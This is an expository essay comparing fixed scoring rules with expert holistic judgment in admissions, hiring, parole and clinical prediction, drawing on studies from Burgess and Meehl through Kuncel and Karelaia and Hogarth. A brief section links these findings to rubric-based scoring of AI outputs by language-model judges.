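# Fixed rules versus expert judgment in assessing people, and what the record predicts for rubric-based AI oversight

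## What mechanical and holistic judgment mean

Mechanical and holistic judgment are two ways of combining several pieces of evidence about a person into one verdict. Mechanical judgment applies a fixed rule to every case, such as adding up scores, looking up a result in a table, or admitting everyone above a cutoff. In holistic judgment, one or more experts weigh the evidence in their heads and form an overall view. Researchers have compared the two since the 1920s, mostly by using both to make predictions about the same people and checking which predictions were more accurate. They have studied students, job applicants, psychiatric patients and prisoners due for parole. Developers of AI systems now face a similar choice, and some have experts write scoring rules that language models then apply.

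An applicant to a university course has an admission test score, a school grade average and an interview rating. The admissions office puts all three on a scale from 1 to 5, and she has a 4 for the test, a 5 for grades and a 2 for the interview. A committee of three reads her file. One member thinks her grades are enough to admit her, another keeps returning to how little she said in the interview, and the third remembers a student with a similar record who dropped out. They turn her down. If a clerk instead adds up the three numbers and admits anyone who reaches 10, she gets in with 11. So does every other applicant with the same three scores, whoever does the sum and on whatever day, whereas the committee might admit some and reject others. We can only find out whether the committee's freedom makes its decisions better or worse by seeing how applicants turn out.

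The general form of such a formula multiplies each cue (one piece of evidence, such as a test score) by a weight and adds the products:

score = w₁ × test + w₂ × grades + w₃ × interview

The clerk's version sets every weight to 1. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* (Meijer, Neumann and colleagues, 2020) works through a slightly larger example, with five invented candidates for a management job and four cues: an ability test, a conscientiousness scale, a scale for facts about the candidate's past, and an interview. Equal weights put candidate 5 first with 17 points and candidate 3 last with 11. If an expert gives the test and the interview double weight, candidates 5 and 3 keep their places and two candidates in the middle swap. The assessor's overall impressions produce a very different order. Candidate 3 shares the top rating of 3.5, and candidate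 5 gets only 2.5.

Experts who judge holistically can often explain their reasoning, as Meijer and colleagues stress. A committee that writes two pages of reasons has still judged holistically if no rule fixed how to combine them. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, count a procedure as mechanical if the same inputs always yield the same result. This includes both a regression equation (a formula whose weights a statistician estimates from past cases) and a plain tally, so mechanical judgment doesn't require a computer or statistics. Older writers call holistic judgment "clinical" and mechanical judgment "actuarial" or "statistical" because the dispute developed among clinical psychologists.

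### Gathering evidence and combining it

The interview rating in the clerk's sum is subjective, because an interviewer talked to the applicant, formed an impression and wrote down a 2. The clerk applied the rule only afterwards. A single assessment can therefore be subjective at one step and mechanical at the next. *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (Sawyer, 1966) uses this distinction to classify methods by how they collect evidence and how they combine it.

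| How the evidence comes in | An expert combines it | A rule combines it |
|---|---|---|
| Through human impressions | Pure clinical: an interviewer meets the applicant and decides | Trait ratings: an interviewer rates several traits and a clerk adds the ratings |
| Through tests and records | Profile interpretation: a psychologist reads a sheet of test scores and gives a verdict | Pure statistical: a formula combines test and grades |
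| Through both | Clinical composite: a committee weighs test, grades and interview | Mechanical composite: a formula adds test, grades and interview rating |
| Through either or both, plus a verdict from the other method | Clinical synthesis: a committee sees the formula's result, then decides | Mechanical synthesis: the committee's overall rating enters the formula as one more cue |

The committee and the clerk from the example both belong in the third row. They have the same evidence, so if one does better, the difference must come from how they combine it. If an interviewer who only talks to applicants is compared with a formula that only uses test scores, both the evidence and the method of combining it differ, so nobody can tell which one made the difference.

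The last row holds the usual compromises. In the tutorial's example, the rule can include the assessor's overall ratings as a fifth cue. Candidate 5 still comes first, with 19.5 points, despite the assessor's lukewarm impression, because one cue in five has a limited effect on the total. Meijer and colleagues report that this mechanical synthesis generally doesn't change accuracy unless the impression gets a high weight, and that it makes decision makers feel more in control. They expect clinical synthesis, where the expert makes the final decision, to be more accepted but less accurate.

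In the gathering step, an assessor can either give a global rating, which is one overall score, or rate separate aspects one by one. *Increasing systematicity leads to better selection decisions* treats this choice as separate from how the ratings are combined, and says that most decision researchers accept the merit of breaking judgments into parts, though it is still disputed. A committee that fills in ten boxes and then ignores the total has broken up the rating but still combined the parts holistically.

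### Correlation, reliability and AUC

Comparing judgments with what later happened requires a number for how close they came. The usual one is the correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect straight-line relation). Suppose the firm in the tutorial's example hired all five candidates and ranked them a year later, with 5 points for the best and 1 for the worst. The equal-weights rule had given candidates 5, 1, 4, 2 and 3 the ranks 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Say their later performance earns 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2. The average on both lists is 3. For each candidate, multiply the distance from the average on one list by the distance on the other:

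(2 × 2) + (1 × 0) + (0 × 1) + (−1 × −2) + (−2 × −1) = 8

The last step is to divide by a number found by adding up each list's squared distances, multiplying the two totals, and taking the square root. Both totals are 10, so the divisor is 10 and r = .80.

Validity is how well a score reflects whatever its users want to measure or predict. The standard measure of predictive validity is the score's correlation with a later outcome. (Psychologists call this outcome "the criterion", which is different from the criteria of a rubric, the separate lines that state what a piece of work should show.) Correlations in real selection rarely get near .80. If scores and outcomes both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .30 means that the higher-scored of two people does better in about 60 pairs out of 100, compared with 50 by chance. The figure rises to about 67 at a correlation of .50 and about 75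 at .70.

Reliability is how closely repeated judgments of the same case agree. Suppose one committee member rates five applicants 3, 4, 2, 5 and 1, and another rates them 3, 2, 4, 5 and 1. Their ratings correlate at .60. Reliability limits validity, because noise can't predict anything. In classical test theory the limit is the square root of the reliability, so one such member's ratings could correlate at most about .77 with any outcome. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, on medical school admissions, describes mechanical methods as perfectly reliable, whereas human judges add error of their own. That is true only of the step that combines the ratings. If two interviewers would have given the same applicant a 2 and a 4, the total depends on which of them did the interview, even if the clerk adds correctly. Perfect reliability also doesn't guarantee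 validity, since a rule that admits people by height would be perfectly reliable.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers often use the AUC, short for the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones at every possible cut-off. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome had a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. For example, say a rule scores five parolees for risk. Police later rearrest the two who scored 8 and 5, but not the three who scored 6, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a rearrested parolee with one who wasn't, and the rearrested parolee has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or .83. Guessing gives .50 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, a rule could have an excellent AUC and still assign a 90% risk to people who reoffend 30% of the time.

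### How the question arose

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 men paroled from three Illinois prisons. He took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, sentence and age, and counted the ones that experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Two or three prison psychiatrists (accounts differ) made their own predictions. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Pollock's collection of extracts from Meehl's 1954 book, gives the hit rates. Two psychiatrists were right in 85% and 80% of their forecasts of success, compared with 76% for the tally. They were right in 30% and 51% of their forecasts of failure, compared with 69% for the tally. The psychiatrists' percentages probably overstate their accuracy, because they left an unknown number of doubtful cases undecided, while the tally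 covered every man.

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study is closer to the case of the applicant at the start. It followed 162 freshmen who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939 and compared two ways of predicting their first-quarter grades. A clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude test score into an equation Sarbin had derived from an earlier group of students. Five counsellors, four of them with doctorates, also made predictions. They had the same two numbers, along with further tests, a personality inventory, an interest inventory, an eight-page form about the student's life and a preliminary interviewer's notes, and they interviewed each student themselves. For the 89 women, the counsellors' predictions correlated .69 with grades and the equation's .70. For the 73 men, the correlations were .35 and .45.

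Meehl wrote in 1954 that the two methods did not differ significantly, but Grove and Meehl in 1996 called the gap for the men significant. The earlier conclusion seems safer, because chance could easily produce a gap of .10 with 73 men. Even so, the result reflected badly on the counsellors, since the extra evidence and the interview gave them no detectable benefit.

Paul Meehl, a Minnesota psychologist who also practised psychotherapy, gathered the studies then available in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He counted 16 to 20, depending on how strictly one judged relevance. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the clinician or better, and Grove and Meehl later withdrew the exception because its statistics had been inflated. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, credits Meehl with putting the question at the centre of applied psychology and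 showing that it was a real one. Many clinicians answered that they used both methods, but the facts about a patient still have to be combined in some way, and someone has to choose between the formula and the clinician when they disagree.

One study in the book shows why Sawyer's two steps need separating. Skilled readers of social-work cases rated a number of specific factors from records of first interviews. A crude index made from their ratings correlated .62 with the clients' later progress, and .52 in a fresh group of 47 cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same records, their predictions had no validity and did not agree from reader to reader. Forty-seven cases is a small sample, but the readers had evidently found useful information in the records and failed to combine it into valid predictions.

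Meehl's claim was narrower than its reputation suggests. He thought it was too early to generalize as broadly as Sarbin had, and he asked for research into which situations favoured which method. He also listed the defects of his evidence: the studies often included little information about the clinicians' skill, only five reported results for each clinician separately, and some derived the equation's weights from the same people whose outcomes it then "predicted", which makes an equation look more accurate than it is. But eight studies had used weights assigned by judgment or some other inefficient method, which puts an equation at a disadvantage. In his presidential address to the Midwestern Psychological Association, soon after the book, Meehl said that therapists had abilities that nothing else could practically duplicate, but that straight prediction was a poor place to look for them.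 Later reviews, which covered 136 studies by the 1990s, largely supported his reading of the evidence on prediction.

### Prediction, measurement and standards

Meehl also noticed that nearly all of his studies concerned predictions of success in training, return to crime or recovery from a psychosis. These outcomes can be observed later and show whether a judge was right, but much assessment has no later outcome to check it against.

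An examiner who marks an essay is measuring its present quality. The Apgar score, which Meijer and colleagues cite as a famous simple rule, measures a newborn's present condition by giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour. Validity is harder to establish for measurement, because the evidence has to come from agreement with other examiners or with other measures of the same thing. Very often expert opinion is the standard, and a comparison between experts and a rule can hardly show the experts to be wrong when their opinions define the right answer.

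A similar problem can arise in prediction. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study in which Wittman's 30-item scale and a hospital's psychiatrists both forecast how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. A staff meeting then judged the outcomes, and knowing the earlier forecasts had probably biased it in the psychiatrists' favour. The scale was still more accurate. Among the 139 patients who did not improve, it had correctly predicted the outcome for about 85%, compared with about 49% for the psychiatrists.

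Applying a standard is a further task, because someone has to decide how good is good enough. The clerk's formula had a cut-off of 10. Data on past students can show how often people with 10 points fail the course, but no correlation can show whether that is too often. That depends on how many places there are and on whether admitting a student who fails is worse than turning away a good one. Two examiners whose marks correlate perfectly rank candidates in the same order, but they can still pass different ones if one always marks a point lower.

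An admissions decision usually combines the three: a forecast of grades, a measurement of what the applicant can do now, and a cutoff that somebody chose. Meijer and colleagues therefore begin their procedure by asking what the assessor wants to predict, for instance whether a firm wants only good future work or also a friendly colleague.

### Rubric-based AI oversight

A rubric is a written set of criteria, with levels or points, for scoring a piece of work. In rubric-based AI oversight, experts write the criteria once, and AI judges, which are language models that score a model's output, apply them to far more outputs than the experts could read. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might write that an answer earns five points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and loses three for naming a dangerous drug dose. The AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion,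 and a formula usually turns those decisions into a score. Developers use the scores to compare models, or as a rubric reward, the signal a model learns from in training. In Sawyer's scheme this is closest to trait ratings, because the judge forms something like an impression on each criterion and the formula adds them up. The doctor chooses the weights, as in Wittman's scale, whereas Sarbin's equation took its weights from students whose grades he already knew. The task is mostly measurement, or the application of a standard, and there is usually no patient whose recovery could show that the doctor chose the wrong criteria.

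## Studies that give rules and experts the same information

In his 1954 book, Meehl set out ground rules for comparing an expert with a formula. Both should use the same evidence about the same people to predict the same outcome, and researchers should test the formula on cases that were not used to set its weights.

A comparison breaks these ground rules if only the experts can skip doubtful cases, as Burgess's psychiatrists did, so Grove and Meehl excluded such comparisons. It is harder to give both sides the same evidence. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) sort studies by how the expert's evidence overlaps with the formula's. In many studies the expert has all the formula's evidence and more, such as an interview. If the formula still does better, the result is especially convincing, but if the expert does better, we learn little, because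 the formula might have done as well with the extra evidence. Neither Dawes and colleagues nor Grove and Meehl found a study in which the formula used more evidence than the expert had.

The condition about weights guards against overfitting. A statistician who chooses weights to suit 41 students chooses them partly to suit accidents of those 41. Suppose there are six cues and none has anything to do with grades. The best-fitting equation will still account for some of the variation in these students' grades, on average k/(n − 1) of it, where k is the number of cues and n the number of students. Here that is 6/40, or .15, which amounts to a correlation of about .39 from nothing at all. A standard correction takes this chance share out of the squared correlation:

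corrected r² = (r² − k/(n − 1)) / (1 − k/(n − 1))

If the equation correlates .60 with the 41 students' grades, r² is .36 and the corrected value is .21/.85, or about .25, so r falls to about .50. That is still optimistic, because it estimates how well the six cues would predict with ideal weights, and the college has only the weights from its 41 students. A stricter formula, which estimates how well those weights would predict for new students, gives about .42. Researchers can avoid these corrections by testing the equation on new cases, using a very large sample, or giving every cue the same weight, which leaves no weights to fit.

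Dawes and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania parole study in which officials interviewed 1,035 prisoners in 1977 and 1978 and rated their prospects under supervision and their risk of future crime. The parole board made final decisions in 743 cases and followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, by committing a crime, absconding or breaking the terms of parole. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted any of these outcomes, and the highest correlation was .06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached a correlation of .22. The interviewers had all three facts. With only three cues and about 600 parolees, overfitting can hardly explain the gap, since correcting for it would lower .22 only to about .21. But a correlation of .22 is also weak, and a board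 using the formula would still have made many mistakes.

### The large reviews

Meehl reviewed about 20 studies. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled 136, all on human health or behaviour. According to Grove and Meehl's early account of the same collection, the studies contained 617 separate comparisons, on topics including medical diagnosis, success in training, parole violation and bankruptcy. The judges ranged from people with no experience of the task to medical subspecialists. Because some studies contained dozens of comparisons and others only one, the researchers used the median difference from each study. They put the results on a common scale and set a threshold for a difference worth noticing, equivalent to 60% correct predictions against 50%, or a correlation of .57 against .50.

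By this standard, the rule did notably better in 63 studies, the expert did in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. (The early account has 64, 8 and 64, so one study was presumably close to the cutoff.) Grove and colleagues found the rules about 10% more accurate on average. The popular summary that formulas beat experts overstates the result, because the experts did about as well in almost half of the studies.

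Grove and Meehl count those ties in favour of the rule because rules are cheaper. Meehl once calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. Counting ties this way is reasonable if the formula already exists and somebody has collected the evidence. But Grove and Meehl concede that rules aren't always cheaper. In the mid-1990s, a commercial computer report on a personality test cost about $30, while a clinician paid $30 an hour could usually interpret the same test in 10 to 40 minutes.

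Neither experience nor years of professional training made much difference to how well experts did compared with the rule. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview, which counts against the view that they need to meet people to show their skill. However, how much an interview helps depends a good deal on its format, and these interviews were often loosely structured.

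Sawyer's 1966 review had already examined whether the rule's advantage depended on how the evidence was collected. It included studies in which clinicians had interviews that the formula did not use, and found no sign that this put the clinicians ahead. Sawyer concluded that how evidence is combined matters more than how it is collected, and the later reviews support this. An interviewer's impressions can be useful, but a formula will usually make better use of them than the interviewer does.

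*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes, which are differences in accuracy on a common scale, from 67 studies spanning 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall. In the most rigorous group of studies, which supplied 48 of the effect sizes, the gain was 13%. For violent or criminal behaviour it was 17%, according to Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment*. These gains are relative, so if clinicians get 50 predictions in 100 right, a 13% gain means getting 56 or 57 right. The gain also varied with the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information on each side, so a particular clinic can't use the average to predict its own gain.

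### Hiring and admissions

Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, asked how large the difference between rules and experts is when assessing job applicants and students. They looked for studies in which an expert and a rule had used the same evidence to predict the same outcome, and excluded any in which the rule used evidence the expert lacked. They also excluded equations whose makers had first picked out the cues that happened to correlate with the outcome. That left 17 studies with 25 samples. These ranged from Sarbin's Minnesota freshmen to managers at assessment centres, where candidates spend a day or more on tests, interviews and simulated work while assessors watch.

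The table gives the average correlation with each outcome. It lists one figure for the experts and three for the rules, because many of the rules were equations fitted to small samples, and their average correlation depends on how much one corrects for overfitting.

| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Rule, uncorrected | Rule, with ideal weights | Rule, with its weights reused on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
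| Job performance | 9 | .28 | .47 | .44 | .40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | .36 | .50 | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | .16 | .31 | .31 | .31 |
| Grades | 6 | .48 | .59 | .58 | .56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | .46 | .48 | .47 | .46 |

Kuncel and colleagues emphasize the ideal-weights column. For job performance, it shows .44 for the rule and .28 for the experts, which they call an improvement of more than 50%. Given two candidates, a firm would pick the better performer about 59 times in 100 using the experts' ratings and between 64 and 65 times using the rule's scores. That gain is useful to a firm that hires hundreds of people a year, though a single manager probably wouldn't notice it.

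Under the strictest correction, the rules' advantage disappears, but doesn't reverse, for two of the five outcomes: advancement and academic outcomes other than grades. The correction reduces the advantage most for advancement because four of the five rules there were fitted equations, some based on very few people. In one sample of 35 Black women at an assessment centre, an equation using six kinds of evidence correlated .82 with their rated potential for advancement, compared with .54 for the assessors. With six kinds of evidence and so few people, a good part of that .82 must be luck.

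Kuncel and colleagues regard the strictest figures as a lower limit, since an organization can improve its weights as results come in. A small firm that hires six people a year will be closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, but it could instead weight all the cues equally. The collection includes eight comparisons that tested such a rule, five on job performance, one on advancement and two on training. The rule beat expert judgment in all eight, by between .07 and .17, and these figures need no correction for fitting because no weights were fitted. The eight results aren't all independent, because some use the same people and a different outcome. Still, I think this advantage for simple addition is the hardest finding in the collection to explain away.

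The collection has three weaknesses. One of the 25 comparisons uses the average from a meta-analysis of rules and the average from a separate meta-analysis of assessors' verdicts, so the two figures don't come from the same people. In a study of graduate admissions, the rule's correlation is based on 111 students and the committee's on 23. Some of the samples are large, but 17 studies is a modest number for a practice as common as hiring.

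### Studies that the experts won

Grove and Meehl hoped that the eight studies in which clinicians did better would reveal fields where people should trust clinicians over formulas. They found none. The eight did not cluster in one area or profession and had no other obvious feature in common. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to a mixture of chance and the extra evidence that clinicians often had. Chance is a plausible partial explanation, since some of 136 studies will be flukes. But if the two methods were equally good, flukes should have favoured each about as often, whereas 63 studies favoured formulas and 8 favoured clinicians.

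Experts predicted better than the rule in only one of the 25 samples from hiring and admissions. In that study, Robertson and Hall (1964) compared faculty ratings of 38 graduate students with a weighted sum of test scores and college record. The ratings correlated .74 with later achievement and the sum .54. This is a big difference, but with only 38 people, a correlation of .54 is compatible with a true value from about .27 to .73. The faculty also had one piece of evidence about earlier achievement that was not included in the sum.

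The tie for academic outcomes other than grades depends heavily on this one study. Without it, the experts' average in that row of the table would drop from .46 to about .38, while the rule's uncorrected average would stay at about .47. But dropping the only study that favored the experts would not be neutral, and the other two also have faults, so three samples can't settle the question for these outcomes in either direction.

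Medicine has some clearer cases. In a 1989 study that Dawes and colleagues discuss, a critical-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system based on physiological measurements and chronic illness. In another from the same year, doctors diagnosed patients more accurately than a formula that updated the probability of each disease from the findings. The doctors in both studies had seen the patients, and may have noticed something during the examination that nobody had entered into the formula. Dawes and colleagues argue that a better formula could include it. They add that a later version of the scoring system, APACHE-III, outperformed doctors at predicting survival in intensive care.

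In Robertson and Hall's study and both medical studies, the experts had evidence that the formula lacked, so none of the three shows that experts combine the same evidence better. That distinction is little help to a hospital choosing between its doctors and the formula it already has. If a doctor sees something useful that the formula leaves out, the doctor may be the better choice until someone builds a formula that includes it.

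Some apparent wins in diagnosis come from using different cut-offs. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers studies that tested doctors and statistical rules on the same patients, and attributes the differences in their results mainly to these cut-offs. Suppose a rule sends patients for tests once their risk of a heart attack reaches 2%, while a doctor waits until it looks like 5%. The rule will miss fewer heart attacks and the doctor will send fewer healthy people for tests, even if both rank the patients in the same order. As with the cut-off for admissions, comparing accuracy can't show which cut-off is better.

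### Objections to the comparisons

*In defense of clinical judgment … and mechanical prediction* (Dana and Thomas, 2006) describes more than 50 years of research as one-sided in favour of formal rules. Objections have persisted for just as long, and they vary in strength.

Robert Holt, a psychologist who argued the clinicians' side from the 1950s into the 1980s, thought most studies had put clinicians at an unfair disadvantage against the formula. A naive clinician, as he used the term, receives a file and has to forecast something like college grades without having studied what produces good grades. A sophisticated clinician would first study the job or course, choose evidence to suit it, and test predictions on earlier cases before judging new ones. Holt's complaint has some force, because fitting an equation like Sarbin's amounts to training that the experts in many studies never had.

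Later studies meet part of Holt's complaint. Kuncel and colleagues point out that their experts knew the jobs and organizations and had extensive information about the applicants. The Pennsylvania interviewers were doing their ordinary work, as were the loan officers in a 1976 study, who had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The loan officers were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a statistical method. Selection experts seldom get the last of Holt's conditions, which is practice on earlier cases with prompt and complete news of the results. But equal-weights rules don't use such feedback either, and they did better than the assessors in all eight comparisons above. Holt's sophisticated clinician remains largely untested, partly because so few working experts fit that description.

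Another objection is that formulas often depend on experts to turn the evidence into numbers. In a 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, which was then usually fatal, pathologists looked at biopsy slides and rated nine features of each, as well as the overall severity of the disease. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings predicted survival modestly. The study is evidence that the pathologists combined their observations poorly, but also that those observations were useful, and the formula could not have worked without them.

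Dawes and colleagues ask whether an expert's sense of the whole pattern should count as one more cue for the formula or as an act of combining cues, and admit that it is hard to say where coding stops and combining starts. A study that allows only cues with ready-made numbers may also leave out what an expert is good at spotting. Because of these limits, the studies support having the expert observe and the formula add up the observations much better than they support doing without the expert.

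Admissions committees often worry that a formula will reject the unusual applicant whose strengths don't show up in grades or test scores. Robyn Dawes tested this on his own colleagues at the University of Oregon. He had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee went on to reject, without excluding anyone it accepted. The next year he told the committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly included those below it who seemed to have some particular strength. Nobody noticed, and none of these applicants was rated highly enough to have a real chance of admission. For each of them, there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The screen would therefore have excluded nobody the committee wanted. The experiment did not test whether the committee wanted the right people, but outcome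 data from the same department showed that a single cue, such as the grade average, predicted success in graduate school better than the committee did.

Supervisors' ratings of job performance are unreliable, which may partly excuse poor predictions but also makes the gap between the two methods look smaller, because noise in the outcome lowers both correlations. Kuncel and colleagues give an example in which the outcome has a reliability of .60. Observed correlations of .25 and .30 would then correspond to .32 and .39 with a perfectly reliable measure, and the gap would grow from .05 to .07.

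Contamination is more serious, because it can favour one side. If managers read the assessors' verdict before deciding whom to promote, the verdict can influence the promotions it is meant to predict. That would make the experts look more accurate than they are, as probably happened with the staff meeting's judgments in Wittman's study of electroshock. It could be one reason why the assessors came closer to the rule's accuracy on advancement than on job performance, though Kuncel and colleagues don't test this.

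A critic can also object that a study measured the wrong outcome. An admissions committee may care about originality or a student's effect on others, and a comparison based on grades will count its choices as errors. The narrow gap for academic outcomes other than grades gives this objection little support, because it rests on very little evidence. A committee that wants originality can still be tested, but it has to say how anyone would recognize originality five years later and then compare its forecasts with those of a rule designed to predict the same thing.

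Experts sometimes object that the averages don't apply to them. Grove and Meehl imagine 20 studies of five clinicians each, in which one or two of the hundred clinicians beat the formula. A clinician who has never tracked their own accuracy has no good reason to assume they are among them. Some clinicians would beat the formula by luck, and only a second test on new cases could show which of them had real skill.

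The complaint that statistics describe groups and so can't be applied to a unique person is weaker. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and may choose between a revolver with one loaded chamber and a revolver with five. No group is involved, yet nobody would say the choice doesn't matter. Choosing which group's statistics to use is hard, because a patient belongs to many groups at once, by age, diagnosis and history, and each may give a different probability. Clinicians who rely on experience face the same difficulty, since they too must decide which past patients the new one resembles.

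### Newer comparisons

Much of this evidence is old. Grove and Meehl finished counting studies in the 1990s, and the most recent source behind the hiring and admissions figures dates from 2003. Age alone doesn't overturn a result about how people combine evidence in their heads, but formulas have changed more than human judgment has, and some of the changes have made them worse. In psychiatry, many recent prediction models suffer from overfitting, small samples and biased testing, so their published accuracy is a poor guide to how they would compare with a clinician on new patients.

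Recent direct comparisons have come mainly from research on violence and reoffending. A review of earlier reviews started from the premise that the quality of the evidence behind the standard view was unclear, and found nine reviews that compared structured with unstructured judgments of risk. Psychologists have since pooled 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments of risk. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis for its result. Total scores on the risk tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending better than unstructured judgments did. The advantage remained after the researchers allowed for flaws in the studies, and across populations, settings and outcome measures.

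These newer results agree with the older ones, but the comparison is slightly different. A risk tool specifies which facts to look up and how to add them up, while an assessor without one may never ask about half of those facts. Part of the tools' advantage could therefore come from better evidence rather than from adding it up by a fixed rule.

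## Why consistent rules beat inconsistent experts

A formula can predict better than an expert who has the same evidence because its weights are better or because it applies them the same way to every case. An admissions officer who always counts the interview for too much has the wrong weights. If she counts it for more on Monday than on Friday, she will predict badly even if her weights are right on average. We can't tell which fault she has by comparing her accuracy with a formula's. Psychologists separate the two faults with the lens model, which Egon Brunswik developed in the 1950s and other researchers turned into an equation in 1964.

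In Brunswik's picture, a judge can't see the outcome and has to look at it through a set of cues, as if through a lens. A researcher fits two formulas to the same cues. One predicts the outcome, such as students' later grades. The other predicts the officer's forecasts of those grades, so its weights describe how she usually uses each cue. This second formula is a model of the judge, and building it requires no outcomes at all. The equation combines the two:

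achievement = G × Re × Rs + C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²)

Achievement is the correlation between the judge's forecasts and the outcomes. The other terms are also correlations:

- G is the match of weights, the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the officer weights the cues in the same proportions as the formula fitted to outcomes.
- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcome and the best-fitting formula. Nobody can do better than this by weighting these cues and adding them up.
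- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between her forecasts and the model of her. It drops when she departs from her usual weights.
- C is valid knowledge outside the formulas. It is positive if the students she rates higher than her usual weights imply also tend to do better than the fitted formula predicts, perhaps because she noticed something in their essays.

Suppose G is .80, Re is .60, Rs is .75 and C is .05. The first part of the equation is .80 × .60 × .75 = .36. The second is .05 × .80 × .66, or about .03, so the officer's achievement is about .39. If the college replaces her with the model of her, consistency rises to 1 and the second part disappears, so achievement rises to .80 × .60 = .48. The fitted rule also has the right weights, so its achievement is .60. That is .21 higher than the officer's, with .09 of the gain coming from perfect consistency and .12 from better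 weights.

The model of the judge omits whatever she knew beyond the cues. That knowledge would make up for her inconsistency only if the second part of the equation reached .12 instead of .03, which requires a C of about .23. She would need a C of about .45 to equal the fitted rule. But if the cues predicted the outcome at only .30, a C of about .10 would be enough for her to equal her own model. Experts therefore have the best chance of beating a formula where the formula predicts badly.

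Rs is an imperfect measure of consistency. An officer who always discounts high grades when the test score is low is consistent, but a formula that only adds up cues can't represent her policy, so her Rs will fall as if she were erratic. If the pattern is valid, C will reflect it. Giving her the same files twice would test directly whether she is erratic.

### Replacing judges with models of themselves

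In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether models of judges predict better than the judges themselves. He used personality-test profiles that Meehl had collected from 861 psychiatric patients, about half diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each profile looked from its 11 scores. Clinicians generally believed that the pattern of the scores mattered, so simply adding them up should predict poorly. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses, and then checked both the psychologists and the formulas against the diagnoses.

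The typical psychologist's ratings correlated .28 with the diagnoses, and the typical model's correlated .31. For 25 of the 29 psychologists, the model was more accurate. The models also did better on new cases, so overfitting can't explain the result. When Goldberg built each model from only 86 profiles and tested it on the other 775, the models were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

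Goldberg recounts an earlier experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to predict a value from an object's size, shape and colour. The experimenters made the true rule depend on combinations of the three. After long practice, one person's predictions correlated .84 with the right answers. A simple additive model of that person's predictions correlated .89 with them, even though the true rule was not additive.

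In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) call Goldberg's result the most dramatic illustration of how inconsistency damages judgment. The direction of the result is clear, but the gain was only .03, and the best-fitting formula for the same profiles reached .46. Inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's accuracy by about .07, but valid knowledge outside the model offset more than half of that loss. A much bigger loss, .15, came from how the psychologists weighted the scores, since G was only .68. They would have gained more from learning which scores mattered than from applying their own views more consistently.

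### Typical values

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected the terms of the equation for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. The table gives averages from this earlier version. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.

| Tasks | Number | Judge's achievement | G | Re | Rs | C | Model of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 259 | .55 | .81 | .79 | .80 | .05 | .64 |
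| Field studies | 48 | .52 | .74 | .76 | .84 | .09 | .57 |
| Judges were novices | 200 | .56 | .83 | .81 | .79 | .03 | .67 |
| Judges were experts | 27 | .49 | .68 | .74 | .83 | .17 | .51 |

On average the model of the judge beats the judge by .09, the same gain as in the worked example. But most of these tasks were laboratory exercises, often with just two or three cues, and the judges were mostly novices. In the 27 tasks with experts, the model's advantage almost disappears. These experts were somewhat inconsistent, but they knew enough that the formulas had left out to make up for nearly all of it. They fell short of the fitted rule, at .74, mainly because their weights matched the outcome poorly. (Overfitting probably makes the .74 a little generous.)

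The experts had harder tasks, so their lower achievement doesn't mean that expertise does harm. After adjusting for how predictable the outcome was and for knowledge the formulas didn't include, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices but no better at weighting the cues.

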